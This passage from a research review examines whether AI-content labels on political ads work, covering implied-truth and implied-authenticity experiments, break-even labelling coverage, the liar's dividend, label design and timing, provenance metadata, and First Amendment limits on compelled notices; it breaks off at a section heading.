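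Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that only one campaign website mentioned AI-made content, and that none of the 505 X posts they checked with apparently AI-made images had a label. The image result is less certain than it looks. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the detection software wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 that were not, or roughly one in ten. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so many of the flagged images could have been ordinary photographs that needed no label. The study also left out video, the main concern of deepfake laws, and most of the state laws cover only deceptive content. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a label deters the worst fakes.

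Incumbents used about 20% less AI content than challengers did. If fear of the penalty drove campaigns' choices, little-known challengers should be especially cautious, because voters have less other information to judge them by. Challengers may have more to gain from cheap publicity, or less reputation to lose.

One of Blakeman's videos disclosed its sponsor but never mentioned AI. As Goldin describes it, AI versions of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park for 43 seconds while the words "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stay on screen. The campaign had room for a notice and included the one that does a candidate little harm. It has defended its AI videos as satire, so it may also have believed that New York's law did not apply.

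Outside groups have even less to fear from a label, and a group formed for one election has no votes of its own to lose. In June 2026 Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Donald Trump, announced a six-figure purchase of airtime in Texas for an ad in which an AI version of James Talarico sings in a dress. In the New York University experiment, participants penalized the candidate who made the attack. When a group makes the attack, voters may blame the group instead of the candidate it helps, as they did with ordinary attack ads in Dowling and Wichowsky's experiments.

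## What does labelling some items do to belief in the rest?

A campaign that leaves off an AI label avoids the label penalty and may also benefit from the labels on other people's ads, because viewers who have seen those labels may take an unlabelled fake for genuine footage. Researchers first found this kind of effect with fact-checks, and several groups have since looked for it with AI labels. The extra belief in each unlabelled item is small, but if few fakes are labelled, the extra belief across all the unlabelled items could outweigh the doubt that the labels create.

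### The implied truth effect

After the 2016 American election, Facebook began putting the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on some false stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this notice on 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Everyone rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, 12 true and 12 invented. One group saw no notices, while the other saw the notice on six of the invented headlines, chosen at random.

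The notice lowered the average rating of the headlines that carried it by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.052). The same people rated the headlines without a notice 0.011 higher than the first group did (interval 0.005 to 0.018). This rise, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the drop. It was similar for false and true headlines, and it did not depend on whether a headline suited the participant's politics.

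Readers have a good reason to respond this way. Suppose a reader thinks that a share *p* of headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine a share *k* of all headlines, make no mistakes and flag every false one they find. A headline without a notice is then either true, or false and unexamined, so the chance that it is true is

*p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)*k*)

A reader who gives a headline a 50% chance of being true, and who thinks fact-checkers examine a tenth of headlines, should raise that chance to about 53% if the headline is unflagged. If the reader thinks they examine three quarters, the chance should rise to 80%. Pennycook and colleagues' model, which also allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, predicts a rise whatever the reader's starting belief.

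Their second experiment, in February 2019, used an unambiguous warning. They showed 32 headlines to 1,568 people who said they would share political content online, and asked which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, a second saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Headlines | Would share: no stamps | Would share: "FALSE" stamps only | Would share: both stamps |
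|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the researchers stamped only false headlines, people became more willing to share the false headlines left unstamped. The researchers had told this group that an unstamped headline might be true or unchecked, but 38% still said afterwards that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that this implied truth effect persists even after the labelling policy is explained.

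On average, the second group was right to trust the unstamped headlines, since 16 of the 20 were true, but the four false ones benefited as well. In the third group, the unstamped headlines were half true and half false, just like the full set, so a missing stamp gave no clue to whether a headline was true. The implied truth effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

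The "TRUE" stamps reduced willingness to share unstamped true headlines from 40.9% to 35.2%. A label certifying genuine footage could have the same effect in a campaign. If broadcasters and parties certified their recordings, a voter's phone video of a candidate saying something embarrassing might look doubtful simply because the voter had no way to certify it.

### Reassurance and suspicion

Other researchers have not always found the effect. Katherine Clayton and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags did not change belief in untagged headlines, whether those were true or false. This contradicts Pennycook and colleagues less than it seems to, because they had an unusually large sample, and a smaller study could easily miss a rise of about a hundredth of the scale.

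Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning that social media contains misleading stories. It lowered belief in true news as well as false, according to the summary in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021). A notice can reassure people about the items that lack one, but it can also remind them that fakes exist and make them doubt everything. Altay and Gilardi raise the possibility that AI labels might have this second effect, by warning people that a whole feed is unreliable. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people notice that somebody is sorting the items, or only that some of the items are bad.

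Labelled items can also lose their labels. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had seen a false story marked as disputed later found it more accurate when they saw it again without the mark. Familiarity made the story seem truer, and the earlier warning did not prevent this. The same could easily happen when a political ad carries a notice on television and then circulates online as a clip with the notice cropped out.

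### The implied authenticity effect

In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked whether labels on some media would wrongly suggest that unlabelled media had not been manipulated. Researchers now usually call this the implied authenticity effect.

The clearest measurement comes from Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 invented Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six of the images were real news photographs. AI had made or altered nearly all of the others, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Participants said how sure they were that each event had taken place. A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

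On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by 0.091, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093. These drops are about 0.27 SD, roughly twice what Wittenberg and colleagues found for the same "AI-generated" wording in the United States. The perceived authenticity of images without a label rose by 0.019, or about 0.06 SD, so the spillover was about a fifth of the direct effect.

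Most of that gain went to the real photographs, which people rated 0.024 higher. Unlabelled AI images gained only 0.011, and both that gain and the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. This split makes the result much less worrying, because extra belief in real photographs is a benefit. In the two labelled groups, belief in the AI images, half of which had labels, fell by about 0.04 on average, while belief in the real photographs rose. Partial labelling therefore helped these people to tell real events from invented ones.

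The participants were unusually well equipped for the task. Their average age was 31, only 20 of the 877 were 55 or older, and they scored high on internet skills. Older participants were more likely to believe the AI images. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not say how labels would affect the people most easily fooled.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the largest test, two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. It also lowered belief in labelled posts, even when they were true, so people misjudged both labelled and unlabelled posts.

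The follow-up experiment in *It Works When It Works* found that labels had very little overall effect on belief in unlabelled AI images that people saw afterwards. The researchers attribute this to two effects cancelling out, because seeing labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical of images in general. This explanation fits the mixed results for fact-checks, but it is harder to establish than the overall effect because experimenters can randomly assign labels but not the scepticism that follows from them. If the explanation is right, either effect could be stronger in a real campaign. News stories about deepfakes might increase scepticism, while a well-publicised labelling law might make unlabelled images seem more authentic.

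### A genuine photograph with a false caption

In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, every AI image showed an event that had not happened and every photograph showed one that had. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues was closer to real posts because it paired true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made images. Each participant saw six posts of each combination. One post paired a human-made image with a false claim that an unknown species had been seen at Chernobyl.

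One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI-made image. A third group saw labels that were wrong a third of the time, so some AI-made images had no label and some human-made images had one.

The labels helped people reject false claims with AI images only a little, raising the estimated chance of a correct answer from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images, apparently because they took a missing label as a sign that the claim was true. A missing label showed at most that the image was not AI-made.

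Labels slightly reduced discernment overall. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured it with *d′*, which is zero for someone who believes true and false claims equally often and rises as the two rates move apart. It averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. For a person of average caution in this survey, that roughly means believing 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones without labels, compared with 40% and 25% with them. The drop only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). This result doesn't support a claim that labels seriously damaged discernment, but it gives no sign that they improved it.

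The group with correct labels matters most to lawmakers because it had complete coverage. Wider labelling leaves fewer AI fakes unlabelled, but it may make other misleading content more believable, such as old footage with a new caption or a real quotation cut short, because viewers will trust unlabelled items more as labels improve.

People also kept relying on labels that were often wrong. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups, many participants said that mislabelled images would make them lose confidence in labels. In the survey, participants shown faulty labels still treated a label as a sign that a claim was false. For human-made images, their accuracy was not measurably different from that of participants shown correct labels.

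### How many fakes need a label?

Pennycook and colleagues worked out that warnings on fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the average belief in false news. The same sum is possible for AI labels. Let *c* be coverage. If each label lowers belief by 0.091 and each unlabelled item gains 0.019, the average belief in AI-made items changes by

−0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*)

This is zero when *c* is 0.019 ÷ (0.091 + 0.019), or about 17%. On average, labelling does more harm than good below that threshold and more good than harm above it. The 0.019 comes mostly from real photographs, so the 0.011 that Pawelczyk and colleagues found for AI images suits the formula better, although it is much less certain. Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment gives a third answer.

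| Estimates used | Effect of a label | Spillover | Break-even coverage | Average change at 27% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, all unlabelled images | −0.091 | +0.019 | 17% | −0.011 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlabelled AI images | −0.091 | +0.011 | 11% | −0.017 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | −0.032 | +0.011 | 26% | −0.001 |

If a warning reduces belief three times as much as a missing warning increases it, one labelled item offsets three unlabelled ones, so labelling one item in four is enough to break even. That is lower than the one in three that Pennycook and colleagues give.

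The 27% in the final column is the share of AI-made political ads that carried a disclaimer in the Wesleyan Media Project's October 2026 count. On these figures, labels in the midterms probably lowered average belief in AI-made ads very slightly, or did almost nothing. The margin is thin, and the count misses AI use that nobody noticed. If it found only 60% of the AI-made ads and the rest had no label, true coverage would be 16%. Paid posts on Twitter, about 4% of which carried a label, would be well below all three break-even points.

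These percentages are rough. Pawelczyk and colleagues' confidence intervals are so wide that the break-even is 3% if we combine their most favourable ends and 43% if we combine their least favourable. Three assumptions matter more than the intervals, though.

The formula treats both effects as fixed, whatever the coverage. That cannot be quite right, because at zero coverage it still predicts a spillover of 0.019 from labels that do not exist. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half of their AI images and did not test any other share. The size of the spillover should depend on how many labels people expect, as in the formula for fact-checks above. Suppose that viewers stop believing anything with a label, and that before looking for a label they think a share *p* of images are genuine and a share *k* of the fakes get labelled. Labels then raise the average belief in fakes only if

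*c* < (1 − *p*)*k*

If viewers think that half of all images are fake and that 80% of the fakes are labelled, labelling does net harm when fewer than 40% actually are. If they know the true share, labelling never does net harm, because the threshold is always a fraction of the share they believe is labelled. Real viewers still believe some labelled images, so the threshold could be somewhat higher. But the model does show the main danger, which is that the public overestimates how complete labelling is.

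Many people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups thought of detection software as a way to label images, although there was no clear evidence that the platforms used it for this. The researchers suspect that users overestimate how widely the software is used. Voters who hear that their state requires AI labels could similarly overestimate how many AI-made campaign ads carry them. Telling voters that most AI-made ads had no label in 2026 might reduce the spillover to unlabelled ads without weakening the labels.

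A label's effect on the item that carries it may also depend on the surrounding items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Saying that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when people thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. In a feed where nearly everything carried an AI label, each label might have very little effect.

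The formula also counts only AI-made items, so it leaves out the extra belief in real photographs, which in the German experiment was larger than the extra belief in unlabelled fakes. Counting the extra belief in real photographs as a benefit would make partial labelling look better than it does in the break-even figures.

Finally, the formula gives every item equal weight. That hardly matters in an experiment, where the researchers choose which fakes to label, but campaigns decide whether to label their own, and those with the most deceptive fakes have the most reason not to. The formula should therefore use the share of deceptive fakes that carry a label, which nobody has measured. If that share is 5%, the formula gives a net rise in belief in deceptive fakes on all three sets of estimates, even if 27% of all AI-made ads are labelled.

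### The liar's dividend

Fakes also affect belief in genuine recordings. A politician can benefit by dismissing true evidence as fake, and the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend." The excuse becomes more plausible as people learn more about deepfakes.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a true story misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses, some of which included this excuse. In one version, the politician suggested that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician rallied supporters against the opponents or journalists behind the story.

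Both versions raised support for the politician, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was easy to make, so the video result may be less reassuring now. People who have since seen dozens of realistic fakes may be readier to believe that a real video is fake.

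Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that the main harm of AI-made media is that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake, rather than that fakes will dupe people. The article's main example, an ad for the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton, shows how a campaign can make such denials easier for its opponent. In the ad, an AI version of James Talarico delivers some of Talarico's most controversial remarks, with some wording altered and some context missing. Talarico had made remarks like these, but a viewer who knows the footage is fake could reasonably doubt that. Sarah Kreps of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute thought Paxton would have done better to present the quotes on their own.

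No experiment seems to test directly whether AI labels increase or reduce the liar's dividend, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *It Works When It Works* suggests that labels make people more sceptical in general, which should make a false denial easier to believe. A wrong label would be worse, as Clark and Lewandowsky showed by putting a false warning on a real confession.

The implied authenticity effect should help in the other direction, since it makes people more confident in real images that have no label. How much it helps again depends on coverage. If viewers think that one political clip in five is AI-made and that 27% of those carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled clip is genuine rises only from 80% to about 85%. A politician can then easily claim that a genuine clip is one of the many AI-made clips without a label. If viewers think that 95% of AI-made clips carry a label,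 the chance is about 99%, and the claim is much harder to believe. However, viewers would also be more likely to believe a fake that escaped labelling.

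## Which sizes, placements and timings make people notice and use a label?

Wider coverage helps only if viewers notice the labels and understand them. Experiments on advertising, fact-checks and AI images show that people usually notice a label placed in the middle of what they are reading, or one they must get past to continue, but often miss one at the edge of the page. There is much less evidence that a more noticeable label changes beliefs, partly because many researchers measured only whether people noticed the label.

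### Position, size and symbols

Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, of the University of Georgia, ran two experiments on native advertising, paid articles that look like a website's own. In the first, 242 people read a page with an ordinary story and a paid one, labelled with one of four wordings at the top, middle or bottom. Only 17 people (7%) recognised the paid story as advertising. In a separate study of 800 Americans, described in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, fewer than 10% recognised a labelled native advertisement as advertising.

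In the second Georgia experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, 40% looked at a label at the top of the page, 60% at one at the bottom and 90% at one in the middle, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Yet only 17% recognised the article as advertising, so most of those who looked at a label did not take in what it meant. Wording probably explains some of this. In the first experiment, readers were seven times more likely to recognise the advertisement when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than phrases such as "brand voice".

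The trade site Netimperative reports that the middle label sat in an outlined box, which may have attracted some of the attention. But in the German experiment with a mock Facebook feed, a blue frame hardly changed how many people looked at a notice, so position probably mattered more than the box.

FTC staff also found that labels worked better close to where people were already looking. In *An Exploration of Consumers' Advertising Recognition in the Contexts of Search Engines* (2017), 48 people viewed eight sets of web pages containing search or native advertisements. They saw either the original labels or clearer versions, in which staff had changed features such as size, contrast, wording and position. Recognition of the advertisements rose from about 47% with the original labels to about 68% with the clearer ones. On one page, many people missed a label in the top right-hand corner,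 but most looked at it when staff moved it to just above the headline. On another, staff put the label above a photograph of a car, and seven of the eight people who still did not recognise the advertisement looked at the headlines but never at the label.

Staff changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the 21-point rise. The figure may also be too high for search advertisements. Researchers judged recognition from people's comments, and about three quarters of the improvement on search advertisements came from a fall in the number of cases the researchers found unclear.

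Laws regulate the size of notices more precisely than any other feature, but researchers have rarely tested size alone. The political consultants' study suggests that larger type helps, but most of the Dutch participants who were shown a notice in large white letters did not report noticing it. A law that sets only a minimum size allows a campaign to put the notice where viewers are unlikely to look, which in a video of a talking face is probably the corners.

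Symbols do much worse than words. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal describe an eye-tracking experiment on product placement in a television police series. In it, 8% of viewers looked at a "PP" logo, 88% looked at the sentence "This program contains product placement", and 94% looked when the two appeared together. A glance of 80 milliseconds counted as looking. In another experiment, 16% of people remembered the logo and 21% knew what it meant. "AI" is a more familiar abbreviation than "PP", but a small icon in a corner could easily go unseen too.

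### Four seconds on screen

The federal rule for candidates' television advertisements requires the written notice to stay on screen for at least four seconds, and the Michigan bill on AI set the same minimum. *Sponsorship disclosure* (2012), an experiment by Sophie Boerman and others, compared no disclosure with disclosures of three and six seconds among 116 television viewers. It was mainly the six-second version that made people recognise advertising and become more critical of it, which in turn made them like the brand less. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show whether four seconds is enough. Six seconds would take up a fifth of a thirty-second advertisement.

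Disclosures of both lengths helped people remember the brand. In the police series, viewers who paid attention to a disclosure at the start also paid more attention to the brands that followed. A notice at the start of an attack advertisement could similarly draw attention to the attack, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Viewers were less likely to remember a disclosure if they were absorbed in the programme, and more likely to remember it if they were already familiar with it. The second finding is a reason to use the same notice in every state, since voters would learn to recognise it, although they might also learn to ignore it.

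### Warnings that people must dismiss

Full-screen warnings changed behaviour the most. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from web browsers, which block a suspicious site until the user decides whether to continue. In their study, *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, 40 students searched Google for facts. Half saw a warning beside certain search results, and the other half saw a full-screen warning after clicking on such a result. Each student saw a warning twice.

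| | Warning beside the result | Full-screen warning |
|---|---|---|
| Students who noticed it | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Times students went on to the flagged site | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Times students visited another source | 11 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

Nine of the 16 students who noticed the smaller warning saw its icon but not its text. Students could not miss the full-screen warning, but seven of the 20 thought it was about a virus or some other security threat.

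The researchers then tested eight full-screen warnings online with 238 people looking up facts about local political scandals. People visited a second source in 86% of the searches with a warning and 19% of those without one. The design made little difference. One warning showed a skull and text stating only that the website was dangerous, and hardly anyone who saw it understood that it was about false information. Among liberals, 85% visited another source after seeing this warning, compared with 87% for the clearest warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

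Kaiser and colleagues suspect that people turned back mainly because continuing was annoying. Turning back was also easy, since other search results gave the same answer. The researchers measured which pages people visited but not what they believed, so the experiment cannot show whether a full-screen warning corrects a belief.

Unlike television stations, social media companies can cover a video with a warning until the user chooses to watch it, as Facebook has done with false posts. Covering every AI-made political video would protect people from some deepfakes by discouraging them from watching. But it would also discourage them from watching harmless videos, and they would probably start dismissing the warnings without reading them. These screens are therefore suited to posts already found to be deceptive.

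### Before, during or after

Advertising researchers disagree about when to show a disclosure. In *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content* (2014), Boerman and others found that a television disclosure made viewers more critical if it appeared before or during the sponsored material, but not at the end of the programme. By contrast, in an experiment by Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh, which Boerman and Van Reijmersdal review, a disclosure shown afterwards made people like the brand less, apparently because they corrected their opinion once they knew about the payment.

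*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested timing on a much larger scale, with 2,683 people. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some beside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again without tags. Compared with the control group, people who had seen tags after rating made 25.3% fewer mistakes, and those who had seen them beside the headline made 8.6% fewer. Those who had seen tags beforehand made 6.6% more mistakes in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other.

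The researchers think a tag shown afterwards works like feedback on a test answer, which people remember better because they have just made a guess. People scrolling through a feed rarely stop to guess, so the advantage could be smaller there.

The result also has limited relevance to AI labels. Showing the tag after the headline was clearly better than showing it beside the headline only for true headlines, which people believed more after seeing a "true" tag. For false headlines, the difference could be due to chance. AI-labelling laws do not require any tag on true items.

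Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, found only small advantages to showing a warning before a false headline. They had expected the effect of an early warning to last longest, because earlier research suggested that people process a message differently if they already distrust it. They analysed the answers of 418 Americans who had seen 12 true headlines and three invented ones, with a warning before, below or after each invented headline. The group warned afterwards rated the headlines before seeing any warning, so its first answers served as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, a warning shown first worked at the time, but in most respects it was not significantly better than one below the headline. Two weeks later, people again believed headlines they had once known to be false, especially those that suited their politics.

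The two studies disagree on whether to warn people before or after they see a claim. In the larger study, tags shown afterwards still helped a week later, but Grady and colleagues found that belief had returned after two weeks. Brashier and colleagues, who did not follow people beyond the week, suggest an explanation from earlier research: people remember both the claim and its correction, but the memory of the correction fades. A campaign can repeat an advertisement for weeks, so the label needs to appear every time. Keeping it on screen throughout would also reach people who start watching late or scroll away before the end. Some of Bruce Blakeman's videos disclosed the use of AI only at the end.

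### More detail

A longer label could say what AI had changed, which might prevent the mistaken belief that AI made everything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 people, mostly undergraduates, six AI-made images. Each image carried one of three labels. The shortest said only that the image was AI-generated, the second added a description of the image and the name of the AI model, and the longest also warned that the image might not represent real events.

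On five-point scales, people rated the longest label 0.70 points clearer than the shortest, 1.15 points more informative and 0.55 points more trustworthy. But which label they saw made no difference to how believable they found the images or how likely they were to like or share them. Every image had a label, so the experiment cannot show how much any label changed belief compared with no label. The subject of an image affected its believability more than the label did, and people found images of protests, police and robot soldiers less believable than landscapes, animals and portraits.

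Detail also gives the person filling in the label more opportunities to get it wrong. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a test of a social media design that lets people who post an image record which AI techniques they used, why, and which parts of the image changed. Fifteen creators prepared posts about a war between the United States and Iran. For the same fully AI-generated image of an airstrike, nine creators declared a simulated scene, two an extended scene, two a visual enhancement, and one an audio clean-up, although the image had no sound. For another image, nine creators attached "source" images although they had received no original. A campaign could do the same deliberately to make a fake look well documented.

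Boerman and Van Reijmersdal describe an experiment in which readers trusted a blogger most when a notice stated plainly that a company had paid, and least when it said only that the blog accepted sponsorship and that this might influence its content. A general notice that a campaign "may use AI" could likewise make viewers suspicious without telling them which videos to doubt.

### A caption that few people used

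Most of these experiments drew attention to the label, if only by asking about it. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary reading. The researchers gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California. Some saw the original news photograph, with or without the agency's credit, while others saw a nearly identical AI image, with or without a caption stating that AI had made it. The researchers asked whether the image was AI-generated only after participants had decided whether they wanted the publisher's newsletter.

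| Image | Thought AI had made it | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Participants could only answer yes or no, so the figures are close to what guessing would produce. They make it possible to estimate how many people used the AI label. Suppose that a share *x* of readers noticed, understood and remembered it, and that everyone else guessed as people did when there was no label. Then

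*x* + 0.458(1 − *x*) = 0.516

which gives an *x* of about 0.11. The same calculation for the photograph's credit gives about 0.09. Roughly one reader in ten used either caption, although people spent over 90 seconds on the page on average. With about 700 people in each group, the true share for the AI label could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. It is close to the 8% of German students who both looked at Facebook's notice on a party's advertisement and remembered afterwards that one post was sponsored.

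Neither the images nor the captions measurably changed demand for the newsletters. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Suspicion may not be the cause, since people who already distrusted the publisher may have been quicker to suspect AI. If it is, a campaign could lose support over a real, unlabeled photograph.

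### Who puts the label there?

AI labels can come from the speaker, the platform, a fact-checker or other users. First Draft, an organisation that worked on misinformation, argued that viewers may need to know whether the creator added a label or somebody else did so later, and that whoever adds it should have evidence. Meta explains in its notices whether a label comes from the user's own disclosure or from technical signals in the file.

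A speaker's own label should be easy to believe, since a campaign has little to gain from falsely saying it used AI. In LeeYouk's test, 15 viewers rated nine posts about the war, some with creators' declarations and others with flags from detection software. For AI-made posts, average comfort with the disclosure was 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 when the creator had declared the AI use, and 3.1 to 3.3 when software had flagged it. The images also differed, so the gap only hints that people prefer a declaration. In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but distrusted the image, which is reasonable when a label identifies an image as fake.

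A platform can label posts whose makers don't disclose their use of AI, but it has to detect the AI content first. The software in LeeYouk's test caught 73% of fully generated images and only 35% of partly edited ones, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of real ones. Twelve of the 15 viewers still believed the system could identify AI content accurately.

People's trust in a warning also depends on their experience with the company or institution behind it. In Kaiser's laboratory study, eight of the 40 students said they would be more likely to heed a warning if they knew Google had issued it. One ignored a warning because he thought it came from Princeton University, which he did not consider a credible judge of disinformation. Seven distrusted warnings because of earlier false alarms or overly strict filters, including school filters.

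A fact-checker can judge whether a claim is true, which neither a campaign's declaration nor detection software does. Fact-checkers can therefore use stronger labels, as the experiments with "False" labels showed, but voters who distrust them may reject those labels. Labels from other users, such as the notes volunteers write on X, can add missing context quickly, but during an election the volunteers may support a rival. None of these studies showed people the same AI label from all four sources, so there is no good basis for ranking the sources.

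### Marking genuine footage instead

Provenance metadata records a file's origin and edits, and it can mark genuine material as well as fakes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and users see the records as "Content Credentials". A camera or editing program records facts such as which device or software made the file. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and signs the record with a secret digital key. Other software can check the signature and recalculate the hash, and a mismatch means somebody has changed the file or the record. Each later edit can add another signed entry.

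A valid metadata record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show whether the scene was staged or the caption is true. Missing metadata proves nothing, because a screenshot does not copy the record. A watermark, a faint signal in the image itself, can survive copying better, but editing the image can damage it.

Platforms also fail to label many files that carry AI signals. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and others, who uploaded files with standard AI signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% received a label, and the platforms commonly removed the signals after upload. If one in ten viewers used the labels that did appear, as in the British experiment, about 6% of all viewers would use a label.

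There is little evidence that ordinary viewers would use marks of authenticity. In the British experiment, the agency's credit, a simple mark of this kind, reduced the share of people who thought the real photograph was AI-made by only about four percentage points. In the blog experiment, readers trusted the blogger less when a statement said that nobody had sponsored the blog than when there was no statement, apparently because it made them wonder why the blogger had raised the subject. A "No AI" mark might have the same effect. Putting "True" stamps on some headlines also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp.

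Provenance metadata is probably more useful to journalists and election officials, who have time to check it. A broadcaster with a signed recording could refute a politician who dismissed it as a fake. If an opponent altered a candidate's speech, the candidate could publish the signed original, and reporters could compare the two.

### The evidence on each feature

None of the experiments in the table tested a notice on a real campaign advertisement.

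| Feature | Best evidence | Effect on noticing | Effect on belief | Tested on political content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Wojdynski and Evans | 40% looked at a top label, 60% at a bottom one, 90% at a middle one | Not measured | No |
| Size, contrast, wording and position together | FTC | Recognition of advertisements rose from 47% to 68% | Not measured | No |
| Words or a symbol | Boerman and Van Reijmersdal | 88% looked at a sentence, 8% at a logo | Worse opinion of the brand with words | No |
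| Duration | *Sponsorship disclosure* | More recognition of advertising, mainly at six seconds | Slightly worse opinion of the brand at six seconds | No |
| Interruption | Kaiser and colleagues | 20 of 20 noticed a full-screen warning, 16 of 20 a smaller one | Not measured, but 86% of searches included a second source, against 19% without a warning | Yes, local scandals |
| Timing | Brashier and colleagues | Not measured | 25.3% fewer mistakes a week later with tags after the headline, 8.6% fewer with tags beside it | Yes, news headlines |
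| Detail | Chen and colleagues | Not measured, but the longest label seemed 0.70 points clearer | No detectable change | Partly, images of protests and police |
| Caption under a news image | Adena and colleagues | About one reader in ten used it | AI label raised the share who thought the image AI-made by 5.8 points | Yes, a news article |
| Who applies the label | LeeYouk | Not measured | Not separable from differences between images | Yes, war images |
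| Provenance metadata | Audit by Rijsbosch and others | 61% of marked uploads received a label | Not measured | No |

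## Which labels can United States law compel?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, so a state cannot simply require whichever label viewers notice most. The Supreme Court has upheld requirements that campaign ads name their sponsors. But federal judges have struck down laws in California and Hawaii that required large AI labels on political satire, and it is unclear whether the notices other states require are constitutional.

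### Three tests for a required notice

Lawyers call it compelled speech when the government makes someone say something they would otherwise leave out, and even a true statement can count. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they collected reached charities.

A state's chance of defending a notice depends heavily on which test the court applies.

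| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial notices in commercial advertising | The notice is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Exacting scrutiny | Disclosure about campaign money and who pays for ads | The rule is substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it |
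| Strict scrutiny | Laws that regulate speech because of its content | The law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact from customers.

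A campaign ad usually sells nothing, so a state can rarely use this lenient test to defend an AI label on one. A notice can also fail the test if it is unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a California law required centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion to say in their advertising if they had no medical licence. The Court found this unduly burdensome by five votes to four, because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. The law also required licensed centres to post a notice about low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test to that notice, partly because abortion is controversial.

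### Why sponsor lines survive

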